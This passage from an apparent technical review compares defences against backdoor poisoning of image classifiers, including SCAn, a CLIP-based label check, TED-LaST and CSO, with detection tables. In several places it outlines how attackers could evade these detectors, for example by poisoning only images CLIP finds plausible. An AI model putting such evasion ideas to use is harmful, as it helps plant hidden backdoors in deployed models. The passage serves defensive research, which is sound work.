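The tester should measure the ASR after defence at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold on clean images that neither model has trained on. The defender's fine-tuning images are unsuitable because the expert has learned wrong labels for them and the auxiliary model has learned the correct ones. Both effects raise the images' scores, so a threshold that rejects the lowest-scoring 1% of them will probably reject more than 1% of new clean images. The tester can set the threshold on half of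 the clean test images and measure the false positive rate on the other half.

For all-to-all poisoning, tests should report the remaining ASR separately for each source class. Suppose the attack originally succeeds on every image, and the detector catches all triggered images from nine classes but only 10% of those from the tenth. The average ASR is then 9%, which meets the 20% standard even though the attack still succeeds on 90% of images from the tenth class. For TaCT, the main figure is the ASR on source-class images, as it was before the defence.

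Abad and colleagues also recommend reporting how long a defence takes to run and how it behaves when there is no attack, which shows how much accuracy the defender would lose unnecessarily. They recommend giving competing defences the same tuning effort. In practice, the tester should choose the erasure settings on ordinary attacks and keep them fixed for the dependent attacks, because a real defender can't use an unknown backdoor's ASR to select a learning rate.

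### Repeating the test

Each repetition should train a new backdoored model from a new random seed, with newly chosen payload and cover samples. Networks trained on the same attack may differ in how they combine the trigger with class information, which is the variation that matters most here. Building several experts from one model measures only the variation in erasure.

The BaDExpert experiments usually use three runs, which can be too few to draw a conclusion about ASR. After defence, Blend had a mean ASR of 11.4% and a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 16 points in each direction, so its upper end is above the 20% standard. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow the interval to about 5 points in each direction.

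The tester should also publish the result of each run, since a mean can hide two kinds of outcome. If a defence leaves an ASR of 2% in seven runs and 90% in three, the mean of 28% is not close to the ASR of any model. Comparing the experts' curves across those runs could show whether the backdoor survived erasure in some networks and disappeared in others.

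## Choosing a defence when the backdoor may be dependent

A defender who doubts that the backdoor would survive erasure can choose a defence that doesn't require it to. Such defences make other assumptions instead of separability, and an attacker may be able to violate those too. The choice depends first on whether the defender has the suspect training data or only the finished model and some clean images.

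### SCAn: testing whether a class contains two groups

SCAn, which Tang and colleagues proposed together with TaCT, searches the training data for the attacker's target class. It treats the latent representation r of each image as a sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

Here μ is the same for every image in a class, and ε is variation within the class, such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes ε has the same distribution in every class. For example, poor light should affect stop signs and yield signs in much the same way. The defender can therefore measure normal variation on a small clean set and use it to judge every class.

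If a class contains payload samples, two centres should fit its images better than one. SCAn first divides the images into two groups at random. It then estimates the groups' centres, moves each image to the group that fits it better, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The improvement in fit is

J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μⱼ) ]

where S is the covariance matrix of ε and μⱼ is the centre of the image's group. Even a clean class fits two centres slightly better than one, so SCAn compares the classes with each other. It flags a class if its normalised J is more than 7.4 scaled median absolute deviations from the median class.

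The matrix S helps SCAn find groups that plain clustering misses. Suppose the two centres are 2 units apart. That gap is only half a standard deviation if clean images of one class have a standard deviation of 4 units in that direction, but it is four standard deviations if theirs is 0.5 units. A method that uses plain distances weights both gaps equally, while SCAn gives the second 64 times as much weight as the first.

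SCAn worked very well against TaCT. At a threshold that caught 95% of the target classes, it flagged 0.15% of the clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10, far fewer than Activation Clustering on both datasets. SCAn used 1,000 clean images in these tests, and in another test it still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned.

The result depends on the number of payload samples, however. If n₁ clean images and n₂ payload samples have centres δ standard deviations apart, then approximately

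J = δ² · n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

With 5,000 clean images, J is about 146δ² for 150 payload samples and 2,500δ² for 5,000. The same gap δ therefore gives about 17 times as much evidence at the higher poisoning rate, which fits SCAn's conflicting results on Adaptive-Blend. This dependence on sample size may also explain why SCAn detected TaCT on GTSRB when Tang and colleagues used 800 payload samples, but missed it in later tests with about 118.

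The adaptive attacks also weaken the assumption that the payload samples share one centre. Qi and colleagues vary the trigger between training images so that the payload samples scatter. In tests reported in *TED-LaST*, SCAn caught none of the triggered CIFAR-10 inputs from Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch. On GTSRB, it caught about 1% of those from Adaptive-Blend and 36% of those from Adaptive-Patch.

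Tang and colleagues had tried to defeat SCAn themselves by repeatedly adjusting TaCT's trigger, retraining the model and running SCAn again, but 10,000 rounds over a month did not meaningfully lower the target class's score. They changed only the trigger, whereas Qi and colleagues also changed TaCT's labelling rule, so the failed attempts were poor evidence of what an attacker could do.

They also tested several triggers, each with a different target class. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss target classes when there were eight triggers. It cannot work reliably when more than half of the classes are targets, because the median class is then poisoned too. Tang and colleagues argue that such an attack would be noticed, because it lowered clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% in their ImageNet test. But all-to-all poisoning makes every class a target with a single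 trigger, and it barely lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. SCAn's comparison between classes will therefore probably fail against this attack, even if each class still contains two clear groups.

### Checking the labels with a second model

The payload samples in TaCT, all-to-all poisoning and both adaptive attacks have wrong labels, however the network combines the trigger with the class. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions, to look for these labels. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names, so the defender doesn't have to train it on the suspect data.

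The defence gives each training sample two scores:

S_CLIP = −log p_CLIP(y | x)

S_model = −log p_model(y | x)

where y is the label in the training set and p is the probability that each model gives it. The second score comes from the suspect model after five epochs of training. If CLIP gives "ship" a probability of 0.001 for a frog with a patch, S_CLIP is 6.9. If it gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for a correctly labelled frog, the score is 0.1. The suspect model's score is there for clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct but the network fits the triggered images unusually well.

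A sample is suspicious if S_CLIP is in the highest 10% or S_model is in the lowest 10%. The clean set leaves out the highest 20% by S_CLIP and the lowest 20% by S_model. The defender then fine-tunes the suspect model to predict the labels in the clean set and unlearn those in the suspicious set. A third term in the loss pulls the model's predictions on suspicious images towards CLIP's.

Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the mean ASR fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and mean clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The 11 attacks do not include TaCT, all-to-all poisoning or either adaptive attack, so its predicted success against dependent backdoors is untested. Cover samples might even help the defence. They have correct labels, so many should end up in the clean set, where they would teach the model to ignore the trigger.

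Xu, Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack against their own scores. The first weakens the trigger of a clean-label attack, so that the suspect model fits the poisoned images less easily. With half of the trigger masked at random and its opacity reduced, the ASR after defence was 2.4%. The second mixes images from two classes and labels the result as a third, which is meant to make CLIP's predictions less reliable. The defence reduced the ASR from 85.0% to 0.3% in one version and from 77.7% to 1.2% in the other. CLIP was uncertain between the two classes in the image, so the third label still looked wrong.

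A stronger attacker could use CLIP, which is public, to calculate S_CLIP in advance and poison only images that CLIP scores as plausible matches for the wrong label, such as cats labelled "dog". In all-to-all poisoning, the attacker could pair similar classes for the same reason, but this might make the backdoor harder to learn, because the mappings that Wang, Tian and colleagues found most successful tend to pair dissimilar classes.

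The defence also needs CLIP to recognise the images. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was only 13.4%, and an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image still had an ASR of 100% after defence. The ASR of two other attacks fell to 0.1% and 8.6%, because the suspect model's score exposed them. That score may not expose all-to-all poisoning, because the network no longer fits the payload samples first. A defender should therefore measure CLIP's accuracy on some trusted images before using the method. High accuracy isn't essential, since 32.6% on GTSRB was enough for the attacks that Xu, Yang and colleagues tested.

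The split can also supply images to defences that need a clean set. One such defence, Mode Connectivity Repair, searches for a clean model along a path between sets of weights. Across two classic attacks, it left a mean ASR of 51.1% when given genuinely clean data amounting to 5% of the training set, and 1.4% when given the much larger clean part of the split. For Fine-Pruning, the same change of data lowered the mean ASR only from 21.7% to 18.2%.

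### Repairing a model with clean images

A defender without the training data can fine-tune a copy of the model on clean images with correct labels, as BaDExpert does to make its auxiliary model. Neural Attention Distillation then uses this copy as a teacher. It trains the original model on the clean images to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds most strongly. If fine-tuning has weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, the original model should learn the weaker response.

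This met the 20% standard against TaCT and both adaptive attacks in the confusion training experiments on CIFAR-10. Like SEAM, however, the method assumes that training can restore class recognition without restoring the backdoor. That assumption is least safe for all-to-all poisoning, which those results don't cover. Fine-tuning can also reduce clean accuracy, as it did for BaDExpert's auxiliary model, and the loss matters more if the repaired model replaces the original.

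### Following an input through the layers

TED-LaST leaves the model unchanged and checks each input while the model is in use. It extends an earlier detector called TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics). Suppose the model labels an input "airplane". At each layer l, TED sorts a set of clean reference images by their distance from the input and records K_l, the position of the first airplane in the list. A clean airplane might give 3, 1, 1, 1 over four layers. A triggered frog that the model also labels "airplane" might give 60, 45, 12, 1, because its nearest neighbours are other frogs until late in the network.

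TED compares each image's path with the paths of clean images from all classes, so it can miss a triggered frog whose path resembles a normal one from any class. TED-LaST trains a separate detector for each predicted class. If the model classifies the frog as an airplane, TED-LaST compares it only with airplanes. When the researchers added images from other classes to a detector's training set, the first unrelated class caused the largest drop in AUROC against both adaptive attacks.

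TED-LaST also gives more weight to layers where images of the predicted class form a distinct cluster. The detector then uses the weighted path

[ w₁K₁, w₂K₂, …, w_N K_N ]

and rejects inputs whose paths are more unusual than those of 95% of the clean images. It needs 200 clean images per class, which means 2,000 for CIFAR-10 but 8,600 for GTSRB, over a fifth of the size of that training set.

The method assumes that a triggered image starts near its own class and has to move to the target class. A dependent backdoor may well satisfy this assumption. If a network has to recognise a frog before it can output "horse", the image should stay close to other frog images for several layers.

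*TED-LaST* describes poisoning attacks as combinations of three ingredients:

- **Correctly labelled triggers**, which are cover samples. The paper calls this "laundry".
- **Weaker training triggers**, with the full trigger kept for test time, or "slow release".
- **Changing targets**, where one trigger leads to different labels, or "target mapping". The label may depend on the source class alone or also on the trigger's strength.

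Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch use the first two ingredients, and all-to-all poisoning uses the third for every class. The combined attacks in the paper use two source classes and two targets. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 inputs that each detector caught, calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

| Attack | STRIP | SCAn | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trigger, one target | 99% | 80% | 91% | 99% |
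| Cover samples | 4% | 50% | 83% | 88% |
| Weaker training triggers | 2% | 43% | 99% | 100% |
| Cover samples and weaker triggers | 6% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| Changing targets | 5% | 30% | 92% | 97% |
| Changing targets and cover samples | 95% | 25% | 77% | 96% |
| Changing targets and weaker triggers | 3% | 25% | 62% | 84% |
| All three | 7% | 24% | 54% | 89% |
| All three, target also set by trigger strength | 7% | 29% | 67% | 85% |
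| Adaptive-Blend | 4% | 0% | 57% | 93% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 1% | 0% | 70% | 91% |

TED-LaST did best in most rows, and its advantage over TED was largest against the attacks that combine ingredients. But adding ingredients did not always make an attack harder to detect. TED-LaST's lowest result was against changing targets with weaker triggers, and adding cover samples raised it by about five points. STRIP's 95% is even harder to explain, because STRIP caught at most 7% for every other combination in the table except the plain trigger. The paper gives no standard deviations, so small differences may be random.

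SCAn's results were quite different on GTSRB. It caught only 15% to 27% of triggered inputs from the four attacks with changing targets and no cover samples. Adding cover samples raised this to between 91% and 96%. Perhaps the cover samples restricted the trigger to its source classes, which made the attacks resemble TaCT and left the payload samples in compact groups. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

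The combinations also have drawbacks for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the model with all three ingredients had an ASR of 79.0% and a clean accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 99.8% and 86.4% for the plain trigger. A user who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the drop in clean accuracy. On GTSRB, the same combination had an ASR of 100% and high clean accuracy, but TED-LaST detected nearly every triggered input.

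These detection rates are for a false positive rate of roughly 5%, so they are higher than they would be at the 1% used for BaDExpert. The combined attacks also don't target TED-LaST's new per-class detectors. An attacker could choose a source class that resembles the target, such as cats for "dog", so that triggered images start closer to the target class. An attacker who controls training could also make the model's representations of triggered images more like those of the target class at every layer.

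### Judging the whole model

Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) detects whether a model has a backdoor and, if so, which class is the target. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* adds CSO to several existing detectors, and CSO works best with one called MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for an artificial input that gives the class the largest possible lead over the next-highest score. A class whose lead is unusually large is probably the target. MMBD can fail if the backdoor is weak, or if a clean class has such distinctive features that it also reaches a large lead.

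CSO discourages the search from using the class's own features. A linear model shows why this helps. Suppose that each class has the score w · y, and that for a clean class w is a weighted sum of its training images. For the target class, w has an extra term αb, where b is a payload sample. Now allow only inputs y of length 1 that are at right angles to every clean image of the class. The best score for a clean class is then 0. For the target class it is

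max w · y = ‖b⊥‖

where b⊥ is the part of αb that no combination of the class's clean images can produce. As long as b⊥ is not zero, the target stands out.

In a deep network, CSO uses ten clean images per class to learn a mask that picks out the features most important to that class. It then penalizes overlap with those features during its search, measuring the overlap by cosine similarity.

CSO therefore works only if the backdoor adds something beyond the target class's features, but the backdoor may still depend on the source class. In the linear model, the source image is part of b and can help the target stand out. Natural backdoors, however, use features learned from clean data, so the extra term may not exist.

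The researchers tested a backdoor restricted to one source class by adding cover samples to four ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, much as TaCT does. They trained ten models for each attack and ran the detector five times on each model. A run counted as correct only if the detector also named the right target.

| Trigger | Payload share of training set | MMBD, without → with cover samples | MMBD with CSO, without → with cover samples |
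|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.1% | 66% → 40% | 96% → 70% |
| Chessboard pattern | 0.2% | 32% → 0% | 78% → 66% |
| Single pixel | 3.0% | 68% → 20% | 100% → 94% |
| Blended patch | 2.0% | 52% → 12% | 84% → 78% |

Cover samples made every attack harder to detect, but CSO reversed much of this effect. CSO also raised the share of clean models that MMBD judged correctly from 86% to 96%. The patch attack is an imperfect version of TaCT, since its trigger still sent 24.6% of images from other classes to the target. The single-pixel trigger sent only 4.3%, yet CSO detected that attack more often. The number of payload samples may therefore affect CSO's performance more than how tightly the trigger is restricted. On GTSRB and TinyImageNet, with seven source classes and cover samples, CSO's accuracy ranged from 30% to 92%.

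The paper also tests an attack on CSO's assumption, using a trigger made from the target class's features. The target class is "dog", and each poisoned training image is blended with a different random crop from a picture of a dog's face. As the blend ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the overlap between triggered images and the features of real dogs rises from 0.40 to 0.64. At a ratio of 0.8, real dogs have an overlap of 0.67 with each other, and CSO still detected the backdoor in 90% of runs. At ratios up to 0.5, it detected the backdoor in every run.

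This is good evidence that sharing features with the target class isn't enough to hide a backdoor, but it may not be the hardest test. The colour-reduction attack that survived the CLIP defence on SVHN had a similar overlap (0.63) on CIFAR-10, and CSO detected it in only 36% of runs. The dog trigger was also fixed in advance. A more determined attacker could train their own model and optimise the trigger to lower the detector's score.

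All-to-all poisoning is a problem for the detector's final step, which looks for one unusual class. Every class would have its own extra term, so all the leads might be large and none would stand out. A defender could compare the leads with those of clean models trained on similar data, but the paper does not test this.

### Which defence to try first

If the defender has the training data, confusion training is a sensible first choice. It relies on isolation, but it worked well against TaCT and both adaptive attacks. The CLIP-based split is a useful second check where CLIP recognises the images well. The two methods fail for different reasons, so one may catch a payload sample that the other misses. SCAn is worth adding if the defender suspects TaCT, but a negative result is weak evidence against a backdoor when there may be only a few payload samples.

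A defender who has only the model and clean images can first run CSO and reject the model if CSO finds a backdoor. If no replacement model is available, the defender can repair the model with Neural Attention Distillation and then screen its inputs with TED-LaST. The defender should collect TED-LaST's reference paths from the repaired model, because the repair changes the representations at every layer.

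All-to-all poisoning needs separate treatment because SCAn and CSO both rely on most classes being clean. The CLIP-based split and TED-LaST don't, but their published tests cover at most a few changing targets. BaDExpert detected the full all-to-all attack well, although much of that performance may come from its auxiliary model. Before relying on any of these three defences, a defender can plant an all-to-all backdoor in a model with the same architecture and similar training data, then measure how many triggered inputs still succeed against the defence.
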